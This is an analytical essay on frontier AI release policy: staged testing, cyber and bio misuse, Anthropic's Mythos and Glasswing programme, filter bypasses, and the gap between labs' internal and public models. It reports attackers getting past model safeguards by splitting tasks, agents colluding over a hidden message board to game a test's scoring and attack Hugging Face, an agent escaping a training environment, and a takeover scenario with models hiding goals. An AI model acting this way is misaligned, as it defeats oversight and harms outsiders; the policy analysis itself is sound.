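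Which assumption is better depends on the harm. Gans thinks that testing away from the market works well where laboratory conditions resemble real use, as with many physical products, and less well where AI interacts with human behaviour. The sycophantic update involved such an interaction. But nobody would propose waiting to see whether users get help with biological weapons, and developers test for this before release.

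### Testing on a limited group

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, add an option between keeping a model in the laboratory and releasing it to everyone. A developer can test it on a limited group first and decide about the rest afterwards. They cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a real example. The chance that a test yields useful information is

(users/κ)^α

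as long as the number of users is below κ, and 100% from there on. Here κ (kappa) is the smallest number of users that guarantees the information, and α (alpha), a number below 1, determines how quickly the chance rises as the test grows. A low α means that the first few users reveal a lot.

If κ is one million and α is 0.2, a test with 10,000 users has about a 40% chance of revealing the information, and one with 100,000 users has about a 63% chance. A tenth of the users therefore provide well over half the chance. If α is 0.8, the same tests have chances of only 2.5% and 16%, and the case for a large release is much stronger. The economists do not estimate either number for real AI systems. Both surely vary with the harm, since a few hundred security experts may find a dangerous hacking ability that a million ordinary users would miss.

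Without regulation, a developer in this model tests on too many people or skips the test, because it earns money from every user and bears little of the harm to everyone else. The standard remedy in economics is a tax equal to the harm. That works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, but Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic. Suppose a release would earn a developer $5 billion and might do $100 billion of damage. The regulator puts the chance of damage at 10%, so it expects a loss of $10 billion and would prefer no release. The developer puts the chance at 1%, so it expects a tax bill of $1 billion and goes ahead. Even an honest developer can therefore make the wrong choice by the regulator's standard. In practice, the tax is weaker still because a developer can't pay more than it owns.

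The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. To correct for developers' optimism, it would have to charge the more optimistic ones more. But it cannot observe what developers believe, and they would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore derive a two-stage approval system. In the first stage, the regulator allows full release if the expected harm is low enough, and otherwise limits the developer to a test of a set size. In the second, it uses the test results to decide whether to approve a wider release or order the developer to withdraw the model. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, because it controls the number of users directly.

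This is a reason for someone other than the developer to make the decision, even if the developer is acting in good faith. But the conclusion depends on trusting the regulator, because the economists judge outcomes by the regulator's beliefs. If an overly pessimistic regulator blocks a useful model, they still count that as the best result. They also acknowledge that large companies may influence the regulator.

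### When learning comes too late

The models differ, but in all of them release is a good way to learn only if the harm appears early enough for someone to act on it and the developer can undo the release. The sycophantic update met both conditions, since users exposed the fault within three days and OpenAI restored the old version in one day, but other harms may not meet them.

Releasing models in small steps would do little to catch some slow harms. Students who rely on AI for their homework may learn less, but the effect might take years to show up in exam results, and users may not complain if the tool makes each day's work easier. To catch the harm sooner, someone would have to follow the same students for years and compare them with others who used AI less. By the time exam results showed the effect, teachers would have reorganised their courses around AI and developers would have replaced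 the original model several times. Acemoglu and Lensman use this example to illustrate irreversibility, because schools might be unable to give up AI even once they knew it was harming their students.

The absence of bad news can mislead when a fault is hidden. 虎嗅网 reports that Altman argues the predicted catastrophe has not happened and people should revise their forecasts accordingly. How far they should revise them depends on how likely a fault was to appear. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious fault, and it goes through a year of wide use without trouble. If the fault had a 90% chance of appearing in that time, the probability that it exists falls to about 2%. If it had only a 5% chance, the probability falls to about 19%, and we have learned almost nothing from the year. A model that can learn the blind spots of its own approval system might have a fault that is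 this unlikely to appear. Developers would have to look for it deliberately, for example by putting the model in situations designed to trigger it.

Learning from releases works least well when the harm is irreversible. If a model running on the developer's own machines helps someone create and spread a dangerous virus, the developer can close the account and withdraw the model, but the virus will continue to spread. A developer that has published the weights can't even cut off access, which is why thezvi thinks developers can responsibly move much faster when they keep the weights to themselves.

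In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, a test has no value when the release is irreversible, because the regulator has no later decision to make using the results. The regulator must decide whether to approve the release based on advance estimates of its benefits and harms. In Gans's model, a trial can still protect others, because only those who have already adopted AI are stuck with it. That assumption fits a school that cannot go back to its old way of teaching, but not a virus, which would also infect people who took no part in the trial.

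Society can make some releases easier to undo, and Gans (2024) has called for reforms to institutions and infrastructure with that aim. A hospital, for instance, could keep staff who can work without its AI system, and a company could keep its old software running until it trusts the new one. Neither precaution would help against harms that spread beyond the people who chose to use the model, so evidence about those harms has to come from laboratory tests and small, closely guarded trials before release.

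## Misuse and who gets a new capability first

Premise 3 is that, with safeguards, the marginal risk of release is tolerable. For misuse, this depends on how much a new model helps attackers, how much it helps defenders, and which side gets it first. Anthropic faced this question in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into software that the company gave it to defenders instead of releasing it publicly.

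### Attack and defence with the same model

Someone has to find a flaw in a program before they can fix it or exploit it, so a model that reads code well helps both defenders and attackers. The model's developer can't easily remove one use and keep the other, because a request to look for flaws in code reads the same whether or not the person asking owns the code.

An attacker needs only one working exploit, a piece of code that uses the flaw to break in, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else, ship it and wait for users to install it. Shipping the patch also helps attackers, who can compare the new version of the program with the old one to see what changed. In Anthropic's tests, a Mythos model wrote an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in Windows in 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*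 (2026). But defenders benefit from the fact that a patch, once installed, removes the flaw permanently.

Defences against disease work much more slowly. A vaccine must be tested and manufactured before it protects anyone, and an outbreak spreads in the meantime. But a biological attack is harder to carry out. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides such an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. Chatbots help mainly with planning and some of the science, while other stages depend on materials, equipment and practical skill.

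An attacker must succeed at every stage, so the probabilities multiply. If someone has a 20% chance of getting the information right and a 1% chance of managing all the practical work, the overall chance is 0.2%. A model that raises the first figure to 80% raises the overall chance to 0.8%, which is still small but four times as high, and the harm could be enormous. Anterola and colleagues add that an attacker can often get through a stage by more than one route, so multiplying this way can understate the danger. They judge the evidence too thin to put a numerical limit on biological risk.

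Refusing dangerous requests hinders honest users less in biology than in cybersecurity, at least if the refusals are narrow. Few people need help making a pathogen more dangerous, but security staff routinely ask alarming questions about software.

### Recorded misuse and trials in biology

Criminals and governments already misuse public models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November 2025 it reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used the same tool to attack about 30 targets and had broken into a few of them. The model did 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers got past its safeguards by splitting the operation into harmless-looking tasks and posing as a security company.

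Anthropic detected these operations and closed the accounts, so the cases are evidence that safeguards fail and that monitoring catches some of the failures. They are poor evidence of how common misuse is, since a developer can report only what it notices. They also don't show how much the attackers would have achieved with another company's model, and estimating marginal risk requires that comparison.

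For biology, the most direct evidence comes from controlled trials in which researchers give some people a model and others only the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks resembling the steps needed to produce a virus. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with a model and 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio, found a much larger effect on biology problems that people solve at a computer, where novices with models were about four times as accurate as those without.

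These results fit the distinction between information and practical skill, but both trials tested beginners using 2025 models. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its newer model, Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" working on biological or chemical weapons. A trained team already has the practical skill that the beginners lacked, so the laboratory trial is only weak evidence that a model wouldn't help one.

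### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance. In the Linux kernel, it combined several to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

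Outside testers confirmed that the model could attack as well as search. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anterola and colleagues report that Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, while Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never did.

Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Instead, it gave limited access through Project Glasswing to technology companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits so that these organisations could find and repair flaws before attackers obtained a similar model. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

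The best-documented result comes from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how a single release, Firefox 150, fixed 271 flaws that the model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In April 2026 it fixed 423 security flaws from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

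Few of the 271 flaws would have let an attacker take over a computer. Firefox has several layers of protection, so an attacker usually has to combine a number of flaws, and Mozilla does not build exploits to check which ones would work. Earlier fixes to the browser's design also blocked many of the model's attempts to break out of its protected areas. Mozilla's own software also contributed to the results by running the models, testing possible flaws and discarding false alarms. Mozilla had already used that software with Opus 4.6, a public model, to find many serious flaws, although Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that Mythos found more than ten times as many.

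More than 100 people contributed code to the Firefox effort, and few projects can call on so many. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking and repairing them.

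The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch. He also disputed that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Anthropic has a sound reason for secrecy, since publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, but the secrecy also means that outsiders have to take much of the evidence on trust. They can check the Firefox repairs, because Mozilla published a sample of its flaw reports, and the reports support the claim that the model is useful. Schneier's point about patches is harder to answer, because finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until it is fixed.

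### A public version behind filters

On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview. Eighteen days later, it judged its new safeguards good enough and released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. It gave the Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

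The most important safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. When they flag one, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5. Anthropic reported at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a whole class of safeguards, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

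The release lasted three days. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When the US government learned of this, it barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality and suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when given the same tasks, and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration. On this evidence, the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but the Commerce Department's AI testers agreed that the safeguards were very strong. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique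 in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless programming work.

The filters hinder honest users more in biology. Anthropic had long blocked only a small set of questions related to biological weapons. With Fable 5, it was no longer sure this was enough, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. When a developer can't tell exactly which requests are dangerous and has to block most of the subject, the public loses some of the scientific benefits claimed in premise 1. The company says Mythos 5 sped up parts of its own drug design work about tenfold. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists access without the filter, and in October it also introduced three levels of access for security professionals.

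Layered access of this kind means a developer doesn't have to choose between fully releasing a model and withholding it. The public gets most of what the model can do, and trusted groups get the rest. But this works only as well as the filters do, and by the end of November Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve the filters.

### The race in *The Oracle's Gambit*

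*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out how long a head start defenders should get. In the game, an AI lab has a new model that is better than the last one at both attack and defence. The lab moves first. It can release the new model to everyone at once, give it to the defender some weeks before the attacker, or impose an embargo that leaves both with the old model.

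The attacker and defender then race for 48 weekly rounds. The attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, while the defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Each side attempts one step a week and succeeds with a probability that depends on its model. An attacker with a working exploit can use it every week, but the damage shrinks as users install the patch. The patch takes nine weeks to reach everyone, based on the 63 or so days companies take on average to fix a known flaw. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also work backwards from it to an exploit.

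Both sides play as well as possible. The researchers work out the best moves for the last week, then for the week before, and so on back to the start. They repeat this for every length of head start and pick the length with the best result for the lab, which is the defender's welfare minus a penalty for each week of delay.

How quickly each side finishes depends on its weekly chance of completing each step. A step that succeeds with probability *p* each week takes 1/*p* weeks on average. The researchers put Mythos Preview's weekly chance of finding a flaw at 31% and of building an exploit at 26%, so an attacker using it needs about 3.2 + 3.8 = 7 weeks on average. The same calculation gives these averages for one flaw:

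| Models in use | Weeks to an exploit | Weeks to a shipped patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| Both have Opus 4.6 (embargo on Mythos) | 12 | 13 |
| Both have Mythos Preview (public release) | 7 | 10 |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 12 | 10 |

With a public release, the attacker is ready three weeks before the patch ships, whereas early access lets the defender ship the patch before the attacker is ready. In the full game, when both sides move from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises by about a quarter, from 0.27 to 0.34. Defender welfare barely changes, rising from −13.79 to −13.22, where one unit is the damage that an attack on a completely unpatched flaw does in a week.

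Landolt and colleagues' explanation is that better models speed up both sides, but the defender has more steps to complete and has to wait for users to install the patch. That only partly explains it. The estimated chance of building an exploit also grew faster than the chances of writing and testing a patch, so by the averages above, defenders went from slightly ahead with GPT-4o to slightly behind with Opus 4.6 and further behind with Mythos Preview. A future model that improved mainly at writing and testing patches could shift the balance back toward defenders, even if everyone received it on the same day.

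For Mythos Preview, the best head start in the game is 24 rounds, or about 168 days. It raises defender welfare by 3.48 compared with public release and lowers attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. Holding the attacker back for all 48 weeks would raise welfare by only slightly more, about 3.75. Each week of delay carries a penalty of 0.05, so the second 24 weeks would add a penalty of 1.2 for a gain of less than 0.3.

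### How far to trust the 168 days

The probabilities in the game come from GPT-5.1, a language model that played five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. Each expert read test results for each AI model and estimated that model's weekly chance of completing each step. Because the same language model played all five, they are likely to share mistakes, so the spread of their estimates probably understates the uncertainty. When the researchers drew new probabilities at random from that spread, early access for defenders was still the best choice in 80 to 95% of cases.

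The length of the head start is much less certain. It depends on how much the lab loses by holding the model back for another week. Landolt and colleagues could not get this loss from public data, so they tried a range of values and chose one from the region where a head start of intermediate length is best. If the loss is higher, the best head start is shorter. Because the loss is the lab's own, the best head start for the lab may not be the best for society. The 24-week head start also assumes two flaws, and with one flaw it falls to 12 weeks. The calculation becomes too large with more than three flaws, and Mozilla alone had 271 to repair.

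The game also assumes that during a head start, attackers stay exactly one generation behind until the lab gives them access. But 16 days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which completed the UK institute's simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts. No earlier public model had completed it. OpenAI added its own safeguards, but an attacker who got around them would have closed part of the gap within weeks. The game's single defender is unrealistic too, because it receives the model immediately and can see everything the attacker does. A small hospital outside Project Glasswing benefited from the head start only through the patches that others shipped.

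Landolt and colleagues also simplify the game by leaving filters for later work, so public release gives attackers everything the model can do and looks worse than it has to be. Fable 5 reached the public nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement, but its filters left it about as useful for hacking as the older Opus 4.8. As long as the filters hold, defenders keep their lead while the public uses the model for everything else. The game is therefore good evidence for giving defenders a new hacking ability first, but much weaker evidence for keeping the whole model from the public.

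### A limit on expected harm

Anterola and colleagues estimate the damage in dollars. For each type of cyberattack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm from a successful attack. They do this with and without AI and add up the differences. They then multiply the total by a factor that depends on the form of access, which is 1 for public access, less than 1 for restricted access and possibly more than 1 for open weights.

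They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. A publicly available model with the abilities of Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion. They propose a limit of around $1 billion, taken from a Californian law on catastrophic AI risk. Public access to the strongest models exceeds this limit even with ordinary safeguards, and only internal use falls clearly below it. To meet the limit, a restricted programme for trusted users would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of the public level.

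The researchers say that almost all their inputs are illustrative guesses. The result rises with the cost of cybercrime, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, but even the lowest figure gives about $14 billion. The estimate also leaves out everything defenders gain from AI. If better defence cancelled all the extra harm from simple crimes such as phishing, which make up 73% of the total, about $18 billion would remain. On the researchers' assumptions, then, the extra harm from public access exceeds the limit by a wide margin.

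The limit is harder to defend. The Californian law applies its $1 billion figure to a single incident, whereas Anterola and colleagues apply it to the total for a year, most of which comes from many small crimes. A billion dollars is 0.2% of what cybercrime already costs, so any popular tool that made fraud slightly easier could exceed the limit. They also compare the harm with a world without AI, but marginal risk should be measured against a world that already has GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, where one more release adds less. The calculation also leaves out benefits, so it cannot settle whether the risk is worth taking. Anterola and colleagues say it should inform where companies set their thresholds but should not decide releases.

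Their comparison of company rules shows another weakness in premise 3. GPT-5.5 crossed the cyberattack threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so the company added safeguards and a programme for trusted users. Anthropic's formal policy has no such threshold, so the more dangerous Mythos Preview triggered no requirements under it. Anthropic withheld the model anyway, but its published rules would not have prevented a release.

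### Whom a delay holds back

Withholding an AI model delays only people who cannot get something similar elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds a theoretical model around this point. A state agency or a rich criminal group can steal an AI model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign equivalent, while a small charity that maintains free software usually can't. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, restriction can delay defenders more than attackers.

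In Commey's main example, skilled attackers take just over a year on average to find a substitute, and ordinary defenders take about 17 months. After one year of restriction, 61% of skilled attackers and 50% of defenders would have found one. A release at the start would therefore have made a difference to the remaining 39% of skilled attackers and 50% of defenders. But it would also have helped amateurs, whom a restriction holds back most because they have almost no substitutes.

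Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by open weights, immediate open weights with safeguards, and immediate open weights with almost no safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards came out best in 44%, early access for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18%, and open weights with almost no safeguards in 7%. These shares depend on which assumptions Commey included, so they are not probabilities. With a wider range of assumptions, controlled access came out best in 32% and open weights with safeguards in 33%. The comparison does not treat public access through a developer's machines as a separate option, so it does not support publishing weights over releasing a model the way Anthropic released Fable 5.

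The speed at which open-weight models improve gives a rough idea of how long substitutes take to appear. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, anyone could have downloaded a model with similar hacking ability by October or early November 2026. A head start of 168 days from the Glasswing announcement would have ended on 22 September, shortly before then. The lag is an average over many tests, so a particular ability may spread faster or slower than that.

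Commey also gives a formula for the chance that a head start does its job, which means that defenders finish installing their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the head start in years. Suppose defenders need about five months on average, as in Commey's main example, and the head start lasts 168 days. The chance of success is about 58% if attackers take just over a year to find a substitute, 50% if they take six and a half months, and 37% if they take three months. In the three-month case, even an unlimited head start would raise the chance to only 38%, so faster patching would help more than a longer delay.

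In biology, a delay of the same length helps defenders less. Developers can repair a browser in a few months, but a vaccine usually takes longer to develop and distribute, and nobody can make one against a disease that does not yet exist. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could use the time to screen orders more carefully, which would make an attack harder whichever model the attacker used. Once a model with dangerous biological skills is available as open weights, filters on the public models no longer stop anyone willing to download it.

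## The gap between a lab's internal models and public ones

When a developer withholds a model from the public, its own staff usually keep using it. The AI Futures Project calls the difference in ability between a lab's best internal model and the best public one the internal-public gap. Giving defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, widens this gap. *Beware delaying public deployment*, written around the start of July 2026, argues that a wide gap is itself dangerous, and that people who delay releases for safety may be causing harm.

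### How an internal model shapes its successor

The author's main worry is that an AI takes control of the world, either for a goal that no human has or on behalf of one person or a small group. A simplified path to such a takeover has two steps, which can repeat many times:

1. A lab uses a model internally. The model can do AI research on its own, and the lab uses it to develop a more capable successor.
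2. The lab releases the successor to the public. If the successor wants to take over and is able to, it does. Otherwise the lab uses it internally as well, and it starts work on the next model.

The author thinks a safety test just before release comes too late, even though the takeover happens after release, because the model that did the research in step 1 has already shaped its successor's goals. A misaligned successor might behave well in tests to hide its goals, or outmanoeuvre the people trying to restrain it. It might also escape, or someone might steal its weights. If it were useful enough, competition between companies and countries would create strong pressure to release it.

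The group's scenario *AI 2027* illustrates this. In it, a model called Agent-4 automates a company's AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, the leaders of the company and the government defer to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills humanity in 2030.

Delaying public release also has drawbacks. In the scenario, only the leading company and a few senior officials see how fast AI is improving, while the public uses models that are months old, and this contributes to the failure to act. Delay also concentrates power, because only the lab and its partners have the strongest AI, and it keeps outsiders from using tools that could help them reason, coordinate or do safety research.

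The author therefore tentatively recommends against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use. The group does not want AI to advance faster. In July 2026 it proposed slowing research to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

The argument's two steps give a good reason to check a model before it starts doing research, at least once models can do research with little supervision, but they do not show that releasing the model makes the research any safer. Release helps only if outsiders, such as a government, learn something from it and can then make the lab change course.

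### Measuring the gap

The size of the gap depends on how long the public waits and how fast the lab's models improve. If ability rises by two points a month on some scale and the public is three months behind, the gap is six points. If AI then doubles the speed of research, the gap grows to 12 points with the same three-month delay. A delay that seems modest today could therefore leave the public much further behind later.

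In November 2026, Brinton estimated Anthropic's gap in *If it's not safe for the public*, using a chart by METR, which evaluates AI models. The chart dates each internal model from when most of the company's employees could use it. Between late February and late September 2026, the internal models were on average about five points ahead of the public ones on a capability index called AECI. Accounting for the weeks when Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 raises the average to 5.4.

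A single index can hide differences between abilities. The public release of Fable 5 closed the gap for most uses, but its developer deliberately used filters to keep the gap open in hacking and biology. Developers can therefore narrow the gap where public access is useful without closing it where access is most dangerous.

### Government restrictions in 2026

US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026. The controls may have delayed internal use as well as public access, but *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that they did not delay development.

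Brinton's figures suggest that the withdrawal nearly doubled the gap while it lasted. It took up 19 days of a period of about seven months and raised the average gap over that period by about 0.4 points, so the gap during those days must have been roughly four points wider than usual. Most of the seven-month average, however, came from the ordinary interval between internal use and release, including Anthropic's own decision to hold back Mythos Preview.

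OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June executive order under which the government can get access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order calls this framework voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare calls it a licensing system in practice. Early access keeps some officials informed. It also makes the public wait up to 30 days longer if the lab would otherwise have released the model at once, and the lab can continue its research during that time.

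Several laws also set requirements that apply when a developer releases a model. The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess risks and take other measures before offering a model in Europe if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks before releasing a frontier model, and New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from the start of 2027. The AI Futures Project author suspects that such rules may do more harm than good but is "far from confident". Developers can do much of this work during the testing they do anyway, so the extra delay may be short. Apollo Research's review of legal texts suggested that regulators could also apply some existing laws to internal use.

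The author also worries that making developers legally liable for serious harm might delay releases while leaving internal use alone, because internal use does not harm outsiders directly. But within weeks, OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems during a test. Liability for that kind of harm would give a lab a reason to be careful before release too.

Restrictions on American labs do not apply to their Chinese competitors. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported in June that two evaluations had found Chinese systems matched the best American models on cybersecurity. Epoch AI's October estimate of a six- to seven-month lag for open-weight models suggests a larger gap. Either way, some users who can't get the newest American model will switch to a Chinese one, so a delay by one country's labs limits public access to advanced AI less than it appears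 to.

### The Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*).

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and the research group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, each in its own supposedly isolated environment, used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on a test of hacking skills. About 700 of them joined the attack, most commonly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could trick it. Most of the activity came from an unreleased internal model, and a version of GPT-5.6 accounted for roughly 5%.

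This is strong evidence that a model can seriously harm outsiders before any public release and without a malicious user. It is weaker evidence for the takeover argument, because the agents were pursuing a better test score and the investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The investigation also did not cover models passing their aims to successors.

The incident also doesn't show that an earlier release would have helped. A lab has to test a model before releasing it, and this attack happened during a test. If OpenAI had released the model with the same tendencies, millions of people could have set it difficult tasks, and it might have attacked many more targets. Better isolation and closer monitoring would have addressed the problem more directly.

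The incident better supports the claim that outsiders know too little about what happens inside labs. OpenAI later said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The public learned of the attack in July because the victim noticed it. The investigation that followed covered almost nothing outside a single week and, by agreement, did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. Outsiders would have learned more from a legal duty to report such behaviour than from access to the finished model, since users of a released model cannot see what its predecessors did in training.

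### Misuse in the short and long term

One objection to closing the gap is that more people could use the newest models to do harm. The AI Futures Project author considers the risk of catastrophe from models like Mythos quite low and thinks that, for stronger models, the effect of delaying release depends on the time frame. Over weeks or months, delaying the first model that could cause a catastrophe probably reduces the risk. Over one to five years, the effect is unclear, because early release also reveals dangers and gives more defenders time to prepare. In the long term, the worst weapons may be ones that future superintelligent systems invent. The author thinks protection against those depends mostly on how well society has managed the whole transition, which is a reason against delay.

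The author also considers a more restrictive policy, in which public models never advance the frontier and defenders always have better models than the public. This might be the best protection against misuse for some years. But it would be expensive, every lab would have to follow it, and if someone released a much stronger model, a public used to weak models would face a sudden jump in capability.

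The reply about the medium term is more convincing for cybersecurity than for biology, where defences take much longer to build. The author expects refusals of dangerous requests to make up for this while hindering defenders only a little, but the broad biology filter on Fable 5 suggests that refusals can hinder them more.

Release therefore looks hardest to defend for a model that gives real help with biological weapons. The author's position does not require a lab to release it. The author adds in a footnote that a model too dangerous to use internally or externally may also be too dangerous to train, because it could escape or persuade people to let it out. For such a model, the author would recommend slowing everything.

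### Faster rivals and copied models

The author calls faster AI research by others "plausibly the biggest downside" of public release. A rival can use the released model to automate its own research, or train a cheaper model on the released model's answers, a technique called distillation. Both bring dangerous AI closer and shrink the leading lab's advantage.

That advantage is useful for safety only if the lab is willing to give some of it up. A lab with a six-month lead can stop for four months to fix a fault and still be ahead. OpenAI accepted some loss in September 2026, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying this came "at a real competitive cost". A smaller lead would have made the decision to pause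 harder.

Altman is less worried about copying. According to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, he said in July that distillation was not among his ten biggest worries, although he would rather people did not do it. His reason was that he expects OpenAI's revenue from running models for customers to cover the cost of training new ones. That may be true, but it does not address the concern that copying spreads dangerous abilities or shortens the time available for safety research.

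The AI Futures Project author guesses that the benefits of release outweigh this drawback, and suggests that developers could block the use of public models for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has started trying to do. Such a block would also hinder outside safety researchers, who run many of the same experiments. If the main danger is AI that builds better AI, the public would also lose access to the ability it most needs to see.

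### Delay as a first step

Delaying release might still be worthwhile if it also led labs to slow their internal work. The author thinks this is quite possible, and asks people who favour delay for this reason to say so.

In November 2026, Anthropic combined a pause in releases with limits on its own training and research, so the measures can go together. But OpenAI's pause that September followed an accident inside the company, and the government's restrictions in June did not limit development. Delaying a release could even reduce the pressure for further measures, if officials see that a dangerous model is not on sale and conclude that someone has dealt with the problem.

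### Early access for outsiders

A lab could also let independent researchers and officials use a model before the public can. The author concedes that this would bring some of the benefits of release, but guesses that it "misses out on most" of them. Whether the guess is right depends on which benefit matters most.

A few outsiders with deep access may be better at detecting misalignment than millions of users. The Hugging Face investigators examined about 1,300 records of agents at work, including their private reasoning, which no ordinary customer would have seen. Early access works well for this purpose if the outsiders can choose what to investigate and can publish what they find.

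Announcing a model without releasing it does less for public awareness than a public release would. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after internal use began and described what it could do, so people without access could read about it. But they could not check the description against their own work, and many people take a new ability seriously only once they have tried it.

Of the problems the gap creates, early access does the least to address concentrated power, because the lab or the government chooses the partners and can drop them. In *AI 2027*, a few senior officials know what is happening, but that is not enough. Giving early access to several hundred universities, companies and public bodies from different countries would help more, though a large enough programme has nearly the same risks as a public release. According to Mills, some lab staff want to reserve future frontier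 models for internal use. If labs did so, the gap could become permanent.

### Public use before internal research

Some critics want labs to release a model publicly before using it for internal research. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, starts from Amodei's proposal that a lab should wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would require the lab to release the model to the public during that time, so that no model could help build its successor until people had used it for at least 90 days. Brinton would also let labs use only publicly released models for internal research. The AI Futures Project author also favours public release first for models that can nearly or fully automate AI research.

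Unlike an ordinary delay, this rule affects step 1 of the takeover argument. If a model were too dangerous to release, the lab could not use it to build a stronger one. The public would also have seen every model that helped build another.

A serious drawback of the rule is that it would give a lab eager to use a new model for research a strong reason to judge it safe for the public, which might weaken release standards instead of restraining research. The rule would also need to cover filters, because 90 days of public use of a filtered version would reveal little about an unfiltered version doing the research. A model that can hide its aims in tests might also hide them from customers for 90 days.

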